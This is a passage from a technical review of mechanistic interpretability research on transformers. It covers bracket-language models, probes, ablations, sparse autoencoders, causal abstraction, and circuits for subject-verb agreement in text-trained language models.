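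Redundant components can hide a mechanism in a similar way. The four first-layer heads in Jiang's bracket transformers had nearly identical attention patterns and all contributed to the same encoding of depth. Removing one head at a time could make each look unnecessary, even though the model needs the encoding they produce together.

An ablation can have a clear effect that contradicts the hypothesis. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines a 160-million-parameter language model that chose the right answer 31.7% of the time on a two-option task. A probe found a direction that marked whether the input contained a repetition. If that direction had caused the errors, removing it should have raised accuracy. Instead, accuracy fell to 29.0%, and subtracting four times as much lowered it to 23.0%.

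### A decodable procedure that the output does not read

When a task has a known formula, probes can make a whole algorithm seem to appear inside a network. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained transformers to find one digit of a number N written in base B. If D is the position of the digit, counted from zero on the right, the answer is

⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and "mod B" means the remainder after dividing by B. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, the steps give 16, then 15.94, then 15, and the answer is 15. Three ten-layer models averaged 99.83% on combinations of N and B that they had not seen.

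The prompt gives N, then B, then D. At the position of D, linear probes recovered Bᴰ almost perfectly and N / Bᴰ with an R² of 0.96 (1 would be perfect). A linear formula using N, B and D directly reached only 0.25 and 0.50 respectively, so these quantities were much easier to read from the network's vectors than from the inputs. It looked as if the model worked through the formula and used the result to produce its answer.

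To test this, Darade and Thorat replaced only what the answer positions read from the position of D, using vectors from another problem. If the answer positions were reading N / Bᴰ, a different N or B in the other problem should have changed the answer, but it never did. When the other problem differed only in D, the model gave that problem's answer 99.84% of the time. The position of D contained the quotient, but the answer positions read only the value of D from it.

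Similarly, a search for the attention links that the models needed found that N, B and D reached the answer positions by mostly separate routes. The models still scored 93.4% with about a fifth of the candidate links. Probes could also decode the intermediate quantities to a substantial degree in untrained networks with random weights, so some of what the probes found came from the architecture and the input format. Darade and Thorat did not work out how the answer positions combine the three numbers, so the models may still carry out some version of the formula there.

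### A circuit traced from input to output

Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026), in *Circuit explained*, started from the output and worked backwards. Their transformer has two layers that read a prompt and two that write the answer. Each prompt defines some symbols and asks a question, for example:

| Part of the prompt | Text |
|---|---|
| Definitions of colours | A = red, B = blue, D = pink |
| Example of the function S | B S D = pink blue pink |
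| Question | A S B |
| Correct answer | blue red blue |

In the example, S produces the symbol after it, then the symbol before it, then the symbol after it again. The model scored 94% on new combinations of functions and colours.

Tang and colleagues identified the attention heads behind each step. Some heads link the first *pink* in the example to D and encode D's position, which is third. Others compute B's position in the question, also third, and attach it to *blue*. A final head attends to the colour whose position in the question matches the one from the example, and copies that colour to the output. The same lookup then supplies the remaining colours.

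If this account is right, exchanging the positions of A and B inside the model should move the final head's attention from the correct colour to the other one. Tang and colleagues exchanged them at the first head that passes these positions on, and the attention moved as predicted. Shuffling positions at random had no such systematic effect. The exchange reduced accuracy from 94% to 76%. The output changed less than the attention because other heads did similar work, and removing any single head made little difference to the model's performance.

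The algorithm also explains why linear probes could not identify which function a prompt contained. The model can work without a label for the function because it takes the order of the symbols from the example each time.

A second model with more layers, fewer heads and longer answers has a similar circuit. But the mechanism is narrow. Writing the function symbol first, as in S A B, reduced accuracy to chance, because the mechanism depends on the function symbol coming second. The task also has no functions inside other functions, so the circuit does not have to handle nesting.

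## Can attention patterns and learned features identify the algorithm?

A head that attends to the innermost open bracket is not enough to show that the model works like a stack. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proves that a transformer can predict nested brackets perfectly with attention patterns that reveal nothing about nesting. The theorem concerns which networks can solve the task, so finding clearer attention patterns in later models would not contradict it.

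### Matched brackets must cancel

The theorem covers two-layer transformers and brackets of limited depth. It assumes that the first layer's vector for a bracket depends only on the bracket's type and depth. In the second layer, a reading position r adds up a contribution from every bracket b so far:

u(b, r) = exp(score that r gives to b) × W e_b,

where e_b is the first-layer vector for b and W is the matrix that determines what information the head moves. Attention normally divides this sum by the total weight, but layer normalisation rescales the result anyway, so the division makes no difference.

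Once a pair of brackets is closed, it has no influence on which closing bracket is correct later. Wen and colleagues prove that the pair's contributions must therefore cancel:

u(opening, r) + u(closing, r) = 0.

If the opening bracket gets twice the weight of its partner, the vector that the head moves from it must be half as long and point the opposite way. Those vectors are the same for every reader, so the ratio between the two weights must be the same too. Written in terms of scores, this is the *balance condition*:

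(e_open − e_close)ᵀ W_Kᵀ W_Q (e_r − e_r′) = 0,

for every matched pair and any two closing brackets r and r′ that leave other brackets open. W_Q and W_K are the matrices that produce queries and keys.

The proof inserts more and more matched pairs into a string. Take a string that ends in a closing bracket and still has a bracket open, and add β copies of the same pair. The correct closing bracket stays the same. The sum in the second layer changes from v to v + βs, where s is the combined contribution of one pair. After rescaling, the feed-forward layers receive

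(v + βs) / ‖v + βs‖.

If s is not zero, the total contribution of the inserted pairs eventually becomes much larger than v. For example, if v has length 1 and s has length 0.1, then after 100 pairs the inserted brackets contribute ten times as much as the original string. Only v contains the type of the innermost open bracket, so with enough pairs the model would make almost the same prediction whether the correct bracket was `]` or `)`. A model that predicts optimally at every length must therefore have s = 0. The argument resembles the pumping lemma, a standard tool for proving limits on simple grammars by repeating part of a string.

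Real models train on strings of limited length and do not reach the exact optimum. Wen and colleagues prove an approximate version for these models, in which the length of s is at most C/N times the size of the attention output on a short reference string, where N is the length of the training strings and C is a constant. Matched pairs therefore have to cancel more precisely as the training strings get longer.

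### How uniform attention solves the task

Suppose every position gives the same weight to all earlier positions. All the scores are equal, so the balance condition holds automatically. The network can then do the work with the vectors it moves. Each opening bracket contributes a vector for its type and depth, and its partner contributes the same vector with a minus sign. In the string `([]{}`, let r, s and c stand for the round, square and curly vectors, with the depth as a subscript:

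| Token | ( | [ | ] | { | } |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | r₁ | s₂ | −s₂ | c₂ | −c₂ |
| Sum so far | r₁ | r₁ + s₂ | r₁ | r₁ + c₂ | r₁ |

The sum always contains exactly the brackets that are still open. The feed-forward layers get the current depth from the last bracket, so they can pick out the vector at that depth and predict the matching closing bracket. Wen and colleagues prove that such a network can generate bracket strings of any length and bounded depth without position information, as long as each string has a start symbol. The models they trained with attention fixed to be uniform exceeded 99% accuracy. The GPT variant with uniform attention on the cfg3 grammars shows that this is not limited to brackets.

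This network's algorithm is easy to understand, and it even keeps something like a full stack. But the stack is in the sums of the vectors that attention moves, so a plot of the attention weights would show only uniform averaging.

### One matrix in two different networks

Looking at weights instead of attention does not solve the problem. Wen and colleagues also consider *pruning* a large transformer with random weights, which means setting some of those weights to zero. They prove that if the random transformer is wide enough and has four times as many layers as a target transformer, some pruned version of it almost certainly approximates the target as closely as required.

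Half of the large network's layers are enough to imitate the target. The other half can be anywhere in the network and only have to pass their input on unchanged. For any single weight matrix and two target transformers that compute different functions, the large network can be pruned to imitate each target so that the matrix is identical in both pruned versions. Examining only that matrix therefore cannot show which of the two functions the pruned network computes.

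This result is a weaker basis for scepticism than the balance theorem. The result shows that such pairs of networks exist but does not show that training produces them, and the construction adds an adjustable bypass around layer normalisation. It also concerns only one matrix at a time, so a researcher who traced how the matrix's output affected later layers could discover that the layer containing it did nothing.

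### Attention in trained models

Wen and colleagues trained two-layer models with one head per layer on Dyck-(2, 4) strings of fewer than 28 symbols to find out which solutions training reaches. All models predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy, but most did not attend mainly to the innermost open bracket. Their attention patterns differed between random seeds and changed with the position encoding and learning rate.

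To measure this variety, the researchers trained models from 40 random starts and compared their second-layer attention on a string of four nested square pairs followed by four nested round pairs. For each pair of models, they summed the squared differences between all the attention weights, then averaged these sums over the pairs. The average was 2.20 with a position encoding and 2.27 without one, compared with 2.85 for completely random attention patterns. It fell to 0.24 when the researchers supplied the first layer's output as a separate code for each combination of bracket type and depth. Much of the variety may therefore come from differences in the first layer's output.

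An attention pattern can also look meaningful without being relevant. Wen and colleagues trained a one-layer model to copy bracket strings, and its head attended almost only to closing brackets. This pattern doesn't explain how the model copies an opening bracket. The residual stream already holds the symbol at each position, so the model can copy it without using attention.

Cancellation was a better guide to performance than the appearance of the attention pattern. On strings of 400 to 500 symbols, models whose matched pairs cancelled poorly tended to be less accurate. The researchers then penalized models during training for changing their predictions when a block of nested pairs was added to the front of a string. Matched pairs then cancelled more closely, and accuracy on the long strings improved. The theorem therefore also gives interpretability researchers a property to measure, cancellation,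 though it depends on the attention scores and the moved vectors together.

Wen and colleagues criticize *myopic* methods, which examine one component in isolation. They say their results do not contradict mechanistic interpretability, because researchers may still be able to understand a particular model's circuits. They also accept that readable attention patterns can form, but argue that these may be rare.

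### Why later models looked like stacks

In the bracket models of 2026, by contrast, attention to the innermost open bracket was sharp and mostly stable across seeds. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, by Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), had reported a similar pattern in two-layer models. The two layers seemed to divide the work much as in the construction by Yao and colleagues. These set-ups differ from that of Wen and colleagues in several ways:

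| | Wen and colleagues | *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Dyck-(2, 4) | Dyck-(20, 10) and harder |
| Training strings | Fewer than 28 symbols | 22 to 512 symbols in the basic language |
| Position information | None, or one number proportional to position | A learned vector for each position |
| Size of vectors | 50 numbers | Up to 64 numbers |
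| Random starts compared | 40 | A few per language |

Position information matters because a second layer that receives only bracket types and depths cannot always identify the last unclosed bracket. In `()(()`, the first and third symbols are both round opening brackets at depth 1, but only the third is still open. Without position information, the two have identical vectors and must get equal attention. Perfect stack-like attention is therefore impossible in the networks that the balance theorem covers. A network with position information can still implement the uniform solution by ignoring positions. But the proof that every optimal network must satisfy the balance condition does not automatically extend to such networks.

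The number of bracket types could also matter. The cancelling construction needs a separate direction for every combination of type and depth. Dyck-(2, 4) has eight combinations, which fit in a vector of 50 numbers. Dyck-(20, 10) has 200, far more than 64 numbers can keep fully separate. Retrieving one bracket takes much less space. Retrieval also suits long strings better, because small errors in cancellation add up over hundreds of matched pairs. These are only likely reasons, since a trained network might still pack 200 combinations into 64 numbers imperfectly.

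The results differ partly because the measurements differ. Sharma and colleagues measured attention only at closing brackets, while the variation score covers every position. Two models that matched closing brackets in the same way could still get a high variation score if their attention differed elsewhere. However, Wen and colleagues also marked the innermost open brackets on their attention maps, and the models often attended to other symbols. They report similar results for a range of bracket languages and architectures, so the difference is not due to one unusual setting. Varying the number of bracket types, string length and position encoding one at a time in the same architecture would show which of them matters.

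### Sparse autoencoders on formal languages

If individual heads and neurons are unreliable units, researchers can look for better ones with sparse autoencoders. From a model's vector x, an autoencoder computes a list of features f, most of them zero, and a reconstruction x̂:

f = ReLU(W₁ x + b₁), x̂ = W₂ f + b₂.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training makes x̂ close to x while keeping few entries of f active, in the hope that each feature will stand for one thing. Two common ways to limit the active entries are an *L1 penalty*, which adds their total size to the training error, and *top-k*, which keeps only the k largest.

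Menon and colleagues trained many sparse autoencoders on two-layer transformers that had learned brackets, arithmetic expressions or a small grammar of English. Besides the counting feature for arithmetic, they found features that matched meaningful parts of each grammar. One bracket feature was active only above a certain depth. Another feature's value at each opening bracket determined its value at the matching closing bracket. The English model had features for each part of speech.

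To check how much the autoencoders preserved, Menon and colleagues substituted the reconstructed vectors for the originals and let the models generate text. The models themselves produced valid strings more than 99% of the time. With top-k autoencoders, the percentage of valid strings depended heavily on *normalisation*, the choice of which vectors to rescale during training:

| What was rescaled | Brackets | Arithmetic | English |
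|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49.3 | 99.9 | 92.5 |
| Inputs | 50.0 | 99.8 | 80.8 |
| Inputs and decoder weights | 3.5 | 69.1 | 50.1 |
| Inputs and reconstructions | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

These are averages over several autoencoder sizes and sparsity levels. With an L1 penalty, the average was 33.3% for arithmetic without rescaling and at most 6.5% in every other case. Even with the best normalisation, about half the time the bracket autoencoders lost something the model needed, so a list of readable features from such an autoencoder cannot fully explain how the model handles nesting.

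The features also had little influence on the output. An adjective in the English grammar must be followed by a noun, so setting the adjective feature to a high value should have produced more nouns. Menon and colleagues tried values across the feature's whole range, in both directions, and saw essentially no effect.

They then added a term to the autoencoder's training. It mixes the features from two positions in the same string and compares the model's output with the same mixture of the two original outputs:

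error = ‖g(λf₁ + (1 − λ)f₂) − [λg(f₁) + (1 − λ)g(f₂)]‖²,

where g is the part of the model that turns features into predictions and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. This favours features that change the output smoothly and predictably. Afterwards, changing the features for adjectives, verbs and adverbs had the expected effects on the next word, although large changes made the text ungrammatical.

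The improvement did not extend to nesting. In this grammar, what can follow an adjective, verb or adverb does not depend on where the word appears, but what can follow a noun depends on whether the noun is a subject or an object. The new method found no such feature for nouns. It also found none in the bracket and arithmetic models, which must use attention to track earlier symbols. Menon and colleagues suggest that the added term favours information that feed-forward layers can use directly over information that passes through attention. If so, the method is least suited to finding the variables that matter most for hierarchy.

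### Simplified models that fail on new strings

Researchers often simplify a network's vectors before interpreting them, for example by plotting the two or three directions in which they vary most. Friedman and colleagues tested whether a simplified model still behaves like the original. They simplified only the second layer of their Dyck-(20, 10) models. One simplification kept only the strongest few directions of the queries and keys. Another grouped the queries and keys into clusters and replaced each with the centre of its cluster. A third gave all the attention to the highest-scoring position.

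A simplified model with only four directions made nearly the same predictions as the original on strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training. On strings with new patterns, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified model often gave different answers. Someone who studied only the simplified model would underestimate how well the original generalised.

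The strongest directions encoded rough information, such as whether the depth was odd or even, which was usually enough to pick the right bracket on familiar strings. On deeper strings, both the original model and a simplified version with eight directions often attended to brackets two levels too high or too low, as we would expect if they encoded parity more clearly than exact depth. But the original model still handled many strings at depths 11 and 12, just beyond the training limit of 10, where the simplified version did poorly. The original model must have been using weaker directions that the simplification had removed.

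A version of the model that gave all its attention to one position closely matched the original on new bracket patterns and did slightly better on deeper strings, where the original was about 75% accurate. At these depths, the original often gave the correct bracket the most attention, but gave other brackets enough to make the prediction wrong. If we described the head as "attends to the innermost open bracket", we would therefore expect the model to succeed in some cases where it fails.

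Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in four-layer models trained on Java code and tested on other programming languages. The gaps were largest for closing brackets and repeated names, which depend on exact earlier symbols, and smaller for whitespace and keywords. Functions nested more deeply than those in training showed no clear gap, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues to the right bracket.

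### How many explanations fit one network?

All these methods can fail because a network has one true mechanism and the tool misses it, or because several explanations fit equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined the second possibility in networks small enough to check nearly every candidate explanation. Their first example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each and no attention. It computes *exclusive or* (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

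Even XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, has several natural algorithms. A network could check that at least one input is true and that not both are. Or it could check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first", and combine the results. These two algorithms have different intermediate variables.

Méloux and colleagues followed two common research strategies. In the first, they searched for circuits, meaning parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour on their own, and worked out what logical operation each neuron could be performing. They found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy and an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations for each, or 45,543 in total. In the second, they began with two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that could hold the intermediate variables. They found 159 assignments of variables to neurons, including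 some for each algorithm, in which swapping the neurons' values between inputs gave exactly the results that the algorithm predicted.

As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Networks that had to compute several logical functions at once had fewer explanations, probably because they had less spare capacity, but the decline levelled off after about four functions.

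Some of this excess comes from counting near-duplicates, such as circuits that differ by one unnecessary neuron. Choosing the smallest circuit removes many of these, but Méloux and colleagues found that more than one explanation still remained. They acknowledge that their networks are very different from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why it would.

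*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis, without a correction for the number of comparisons, found areas of its brain that seemed to respond. Interpretability tools can produce similar results on networks with random weights. The paper distinguishes two reasons why an explanation may not be unique. Probes and sparse autoencoders usually suffer from *underspecification*, where many descriptions fit the same recorded vectors. Ablations and circuit searches more often run into *overdetermination*, where several mechanisms in the network could each produce the behaviour.

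Underspecification calls for tighter limits on what counts as an explanation, and overdetermination for more varied interventions. The paper also recommends running the same analysis on randomised versions of the network. With 20 randomised versions, the chance that a result would be strongest in the trained network by luck is 1 in 21, or just under 5%. This test would detect an explanation that the method produces for any network, but it would not distinguish between two explanations that fit the trained one.

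### Causal abstraction

*Causal abstraction*, the most developed reply to these problems, defines what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. Researchers match each variable in the algorithm to a part of the network's vectors. They then test the match with interchange interventions, which replace a variable's value with the value it takes on another input, in both the algorithm and the network. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of these swaps after which the algorithm and the network give the same output. *Causal Abstraction* presents the theory as a safeguard against "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with a model's internal workings.

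Variables rarely correspond to individual neurons, so researchers usually transform the vector h first. They apply a reversible transformation φ, replace some entries of φ(h) with those from another run, and convert the result back with φ⁻¹. Most studies restrict φ to linear transformations, such as rotations.

The definition does not require this restriction, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without it, under fairly weak assumptions, some φ will match any given network to any given algorithm. Passing the test then does not show that the network implements the algorithm, because φ may be doing the computation instead. The first assumption is that different inputs always produce different vectors, so a sufficiently complex φ can identify the input from the vector and calculate the algorithm's variables itself. The second is that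 the rest of the network can produce every possible output from some vector, so φ⁻¹ can always supply a vector that leads to the required answer.

Sutter and colleagues also showed this in practice. With non-linear transformations, language models with random weights reached 100% interchange accuracy on completing the sentence about Mary and John. A probe with a hidden layer has a similar problem, since it can memorise random labels. As training progressed, however, simpler transformations were enough for a perfect match. The complexity of φ may therefore be informative even when accuracy is not, although Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to weigh complexity against accuracy.

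Restricting φ to linear transformations avoids this result but requires assuming that networks store variables linearly. It also doesn't guarantee a unique answer. In the XOR networks, both algorithms passed every swap without any transformation.

More varied interventions can still distinguish between particular candidate algorithms. For example, suppose researchers cut the attention link from the last position to `]` in `[]({}`, where only the round bracket is open. A network that adds and cancels brackets would then treat both a square and a round bracket as open at depth 1, so it should become less sure of `)`. A network that retrieves only the innermost open bracket should be unaffected. Cutting the links to both `[` and `]` should leave both kinds of network almost unchanged. Cutting the link to `(` would harm both, so that test alone could not distinguish them.

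### Predictions, seeds and new algorithms

Li and colleagues propose judging an interpretation by whether it predicts what a model does on new kinds of input. This is a weaker test than causal abstraction, since a head can be a reliable sign of a rule without implementing it, as in their bracket classifiers. But it covers behavior on unfamiliar inputs, which causal experiments often neglect. Across their models, the effect of removing a head on familiar strings was only weakly related to its effect on unfamiliar ones. An intervention that supports an explanation on the training distribution may therefore not support it elsewhere. Friedman and colleagues found the same for simplified models.

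Repeating an analysis across seeds tests whether a mechanism develops consistently. If most runs develop the same mechanism, training probably favours it, and the finding doesn't depend on one unusual run. A few runs are not enough, as the single bracket model that did the lookup in its first layer shows. But agreement between seeds doesn't show that an explanation is right, because a method that finds the same structure in every randomised network would also give consistent results.

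Attention can still be a useful source of ideas. *Discovering a Zeta Map Algorithm on Dyck Paths via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies a transformer that learned the zeta map, which turns one Dyck path into another. A Dyck path is a string of one bracket type drawn as upward and downward steps. The model's attention seemed to select positions by their level, which corresponds to bracket depth, and a linear probe recovered the level with 84% accuracy. Blocking attention to the upward steps hardly affected performance. The researchers used these patterns to write an explicit procedure that starts at the peaks and works through nearby positions. Mathematicians can check this procedure on the paths themselves, so its correctness does not depend on whether the network follows it.

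## Do the same mechanisms appear in models trained on ordinary text?

Nobody has a complete grammar of English, so researchers have looked for less direct evidence that text-trained models share mechanisms with grammar-trained ones. The weakest evidence is that both kinds of model show the same general phenomena. The evidence is stronger if training on a formal language helps a model learn English, and stronger still if interventions in a text-trained model reveal a mechanism that follows phrase structure.

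### Induction heads, function vectors and self-repair

In *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych argue that hierarchy in the training data produces three phenomena found in many language models. An *induction head* is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it. After "A B ... A", it helps the model predict B. A *function vector* summarises the task that a prompt demonstrates, so adding it to a different prompt makes the model perform that task. In the *Hydra effect*, or self-repair, later components contribute more to the correct answer after researchers remove an earlier one.

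Rohweder and colleagues trained two models of 17 million parameters. One learned from *n-gram* data, in which each token depends only on a fixed number of tokens just before it. The other learned from a grammar that divides documents into sections, paragraphs and sentences, and gives each document its own set of common words. They compared both with OLMo-1B, an open model trained on natural text:

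| | N-gram data | Grammar | OLMo-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | No | Yes | Yes |
| Function vectors | No | Yes | Not measured |
| Self-repair | No | Yes | Yes, but weaker |

In the grammar model, induction heads appeared after about 6,000 training steps, following a curve similar to OLMo-1B's, and the function-vector score began to rise at the same point. To save computation, the researchers did not measure function vectors in OLMo-1B, so their comparison with natural text covers only two of the three phenomena.

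A smaller experiment isolated the supposed cause. Each string had 16 segments, and each segment had a hidden variable that depended on one global variable per string. The last token of each segment depended on both variables. The control data had no global variable. Across ten pairs of models, those trained with the global variable had much stronger induction heads, function vectors and self-repair by individual heads (p < 0.001). The difference in self-repair after the removal of a whole layer was weak, and it was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

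In both experiments, however, distant text did not help prediction in the control data, so training did not push the control models to carry information over long distances. A single document-wide variable, such as a topic, might produce the same phenomena without any nesting. A better control would give each document its own common words but no phrases.

The theory behind the experiments has a similar gap. It has two levels of hidden variables, one global and one local, and no recursion. If z is the global variable and eᵢ(z) is the evidence about it from segment i, then

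log P(z | text) = log P(z) + Σᵢ eᵢ(z) − log P(text).

A model that predicts optimally must therefore combine evidence from separate parts of the text. But the theorem does not imply that it must do this by matching repeated tokens, as an induction head does.

The self-repair theorem also assumes that components which collect different evidence barely interfere with each other during training, meaning that the gradients for every pair are nearly at right angles. Rohweder and colleagues tested this in models with 48 heads but reported only the smallest similarity among the 1,128 pairs, so many other pairs could still interfere. Another assumption is that extra evidence has diminishing effects on the output. Their measurements support this, but the assumption also held in the control models, which showed no self-repair.

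The proof also assumes that the removed component's average contribution is roughly zero once the global variable and the other components' output are known. This is doubtful, because a component that has correctly identified the topic should push the model towards that topic on average. If it does, removing it can lower the score of the correct token, and the theorem's conclusion no longer follows.

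Finding induction heads, function vectors and self-repair in both kinds of model is weak evidence that the two parse in the same way, because a model could have all three without representing any phrases.

### From brackets to English

In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) briefly trained models on a formal language before training them on English web text. They call the first stage *pre-pretraining*. They compared a Dyck language with one bracket type, a Dyck language with 64, a Shuffle language with 64, and a language in which each string is a sequence followed by its copy.

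Training a 160-million-parameter model on any of the three bracket languages before English lowered its final error on English. Training first on the copying language did not, and training first on random strings raised the error. The Shuffle language worked best, and 500 training steps on it were enough. The benefit shrank when bracket training ran much longer.

A model with one billion parameters took 1.63 billion tokens to reach a certain error when trained on English alone. With a first stage of about 30 million bracket tokens, it reached the same error after 1.10 billion tokens in total, 33% fewer. Each bracket token replaced about 17 tokens of English.

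Hu and colleagues tested whether simple statistics explained the benefit by generating strings that matched the Shuffle language in the frequencies of single symbols, pairs or triples, but didn't follow its rule for matching brackets. None of these helped as much as the real strings, so the dependencies between brackets mattered.

But the benefit does not depend on strict nesting, since brackets may cross in a Shuffle language. Hu and colleagues suggest that a helpful language needs both hierarchical dependencies and rules that transformers can learn and apply to longer strings. By their classification, Dyck languages with several bracket types meet only the first condition, which would explain why they helped less.

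They also tested whether the model reused the mechanisms it had learned for brackets when it processed English. After the Shuffle stage, they searched for the half of the attention heads that best preserved the model's performance on brackets. They then trained the whole model on English and replaced the outputs of the other heads with their averages. With the selected heads intact, the model predicted English better than with random halves of the network or with the half that the search had rejected. It also did better on BLiMP, a test in which the model has to prefer the grammatical sentence in each pair. Removing the other heads harmed judgements about word forms more than judgements about syntax and meaning, which suggests that the selected heads deal mainly with structure.

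The selected heads still performed worse than the full model, so the model also uses heads outside this group for English. A head that matters for both languages need not have the same function in both, because a head that is already useful may be easy to adapt to a new function. To find out, researchers would have to compare what each head attends to and what information it moves before and after the training on English.

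The experiment shows that mechanisms learned from brackets are a good starting point for learning English, but it doesn't show that a model trained only on English develops them.

### How the subject's number reaches the verb

Direct studies of syntax in models trained on ordinary text have mostly examined subject-verb agreement. The small model in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* also learned agreement, but from sentence templates.

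Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, applied activation patching to Google's Gemma 2B. In their English sentences, a relative clause separated the subject from its verb. In the early layers, patches had an effect at the subject's position. One attention head in layer 13 contributed most to moving the subject's number to the last position, where the model predicts the verb. A neuron in the following feed-forward layer then promoted plural verbs when its value was positive and singular verbs when it was negative.

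The head's output encoded grammatical number along a single direction. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found this direction using English sentences, then added it to the head's output on Spanish sentences with singular subjects. This made the model switch to plural verbs, and subtracting the direction from the output on sentences with plural subjects made it switch to singular ones. The head's attention was spread over much of the sentence, so its attention pattern alone would not have revealed its role. Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B each had a similar head.

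Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, traced the number signal's route in more detail in Pythia-1B, an open model with 16 layers. Using phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet", they reduced the main route to 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten neurons at the subject respond strongly to plural nouns and amplify the signal. The head carries it to the last position, where the other eight neurons raise or lower the probabilities of the verb forms.

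They measured the model's preference for the correct verb as

G = average of log (probability of the correct verb / probability of the wrong verb).

The unmodified model had G = 3.48, so the correct verb was typically about 32 times as likely as the wrong one. Replacing the circuit's activity with its average lowered G to 0.76, a loss of 78%. Copying in the circuit's activity from the sentence with the opposite grammatical number lowered G to −2.29, which is 83% of the way to a complete reversal (−3.48).

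They had found the circuit using only subjects followed by a prepositional phrase, but it also worked for other sentences:

| Sentences | Preference lost after averaging (%) | Share of a full reversal after swapping (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase after the subject | 78 | 83 |
| Relative clause about its own subject ("that saw the man") | 86 | 89 |
| Relative clause about its object ("that the man saw") | 76 | 80 |
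| Nothing between subject and verb | 67 | 78 |
| Sentences from Wikipedia | 73 | 82 |

It failed when an adverb followed the usual sentence beginning.

Yao and colleagues also followed the circuit through training. After 2,000 of 143,000 steps, the model already handled 99.0% of the sentence pairs correctly, and it ended at 94.8%. Two heads in layer 15 carried the grammatical number at first, but by step 18,000 a head in layer 13 had become the most important. Ten smaller Pythia models with different random seeds showed similar changes. In all eleven models, the set of the three most important heads changed between step 2,000 and the end of training. A model's internal mechanism can therefore change long after its behaviour has settled.

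Even at a single point in training, a model may have more than one adequate circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports 75 agreement circuits from five models, found using different samples of words. The circuits from each model differed in their connections, but on average they kept between 89.5% and 93.8% of that model's accuracy. Circuits from samples with similar word frequencies differed about as much as circuits from samples with different frequencies, so much of the variation came from the search and the choice of examples.

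The signal for grammatical number seems more consistent across models than the circuits. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) describes a direction for grammatical number in each of six text-trained models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters. Changing a model's vectors along this direction switched its verbs between singular and plural.

*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) compared agreement in 29 languages, using models from five families. Within each model, the important heads overlapped more between two languages with verb endings than between a language with them and one without. English most resembled the languages with verb endings in the third person singular, where its verbs change. However, the prompts named a verb and then gave a pronoun directly before the missing form, so the models did not have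 to find a subject across an intervening phrase.

These studies explain how the subject's number reaches the verb, but not how the model identifies the subject. In "The keys to the cabinet", the model has to use the number of *keys* and ignore the number of *cabinet*. A group of neurons that detects plural nouns cannot make this choice, because either noun can be plural. Some other part of the model has to make it. Finding that part would show whether the model groups words into phrases or relies on a simpler cue, such as choosing the first noun, since even a complete account of how number reaches the verb is compatible with both.

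### Fitting phrase structure to a model's vectors

The strongest evidence that a text-trained model uses phrase structure comes from McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. Their method, DISCOVER, tests whether a simple formula can replace a model's own vectors. It describes a sentence as a set of *fillers*, such as words, each with a *role*, such as subject or object. Every filler has a vector fᵢ and every role has a vector rᵢ. The formula is

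vector = W (Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b,

where ⊗ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other, and W and b turn the resulting table into a vector of the right size.

Multiplication keeps track of which word has which role. Suppose *cats* is (1, 2), *dogs* is (3, 1), the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, the two possible sentences give different tables:

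| Sentence | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Cats chase dogs | 1, 3 | 2, 1 |
| Dogs chase cats | 3, 1 | 1, 2 |

Simply adding the two word vectors would give (4, 3) in both cases.

The researchers choose the roles, and DISCOVER learns the vectors, W and b that best approximate the model's own vectors. If the model still gives the right answers when these approximations replace its own vectors, the chosen roles preserve the information needed for those answers.

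The first test on large models found little evidence of hierarchical structure. McCoy and colleagues took the vectors that seven language models produced at the full stop after a sentence, and trained a separate network to reconstruct the sentence from them. DISCOVER approximated these vectors well when a word's role was its distance from the two ends of the sentence, but much worse when the role was the word's place in a syntactic tree. The vector at the full stop therefore seems to preserve mainly word order. In the cfg3 models, by contrast, the vector at the end of a phrase revealed the phrase's hidden symbol. But the separate network only had to repeat words in order, so the test could have missed syntactic information that the language models use for other purposes.

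A second test used the language model's own output. McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and English. Two of the English tasks were the question and tense tasks that McCoy, Frank and Linzen had used in 2020 to distinguish hierarchical rules from linear ones. In the question task, the model had to turn sentences such as "The professor who the painter will encourage would visit the musician" into questions, in this case one that begins with *would*. GPT-OSS was right more than 96% of the time on both tasks.

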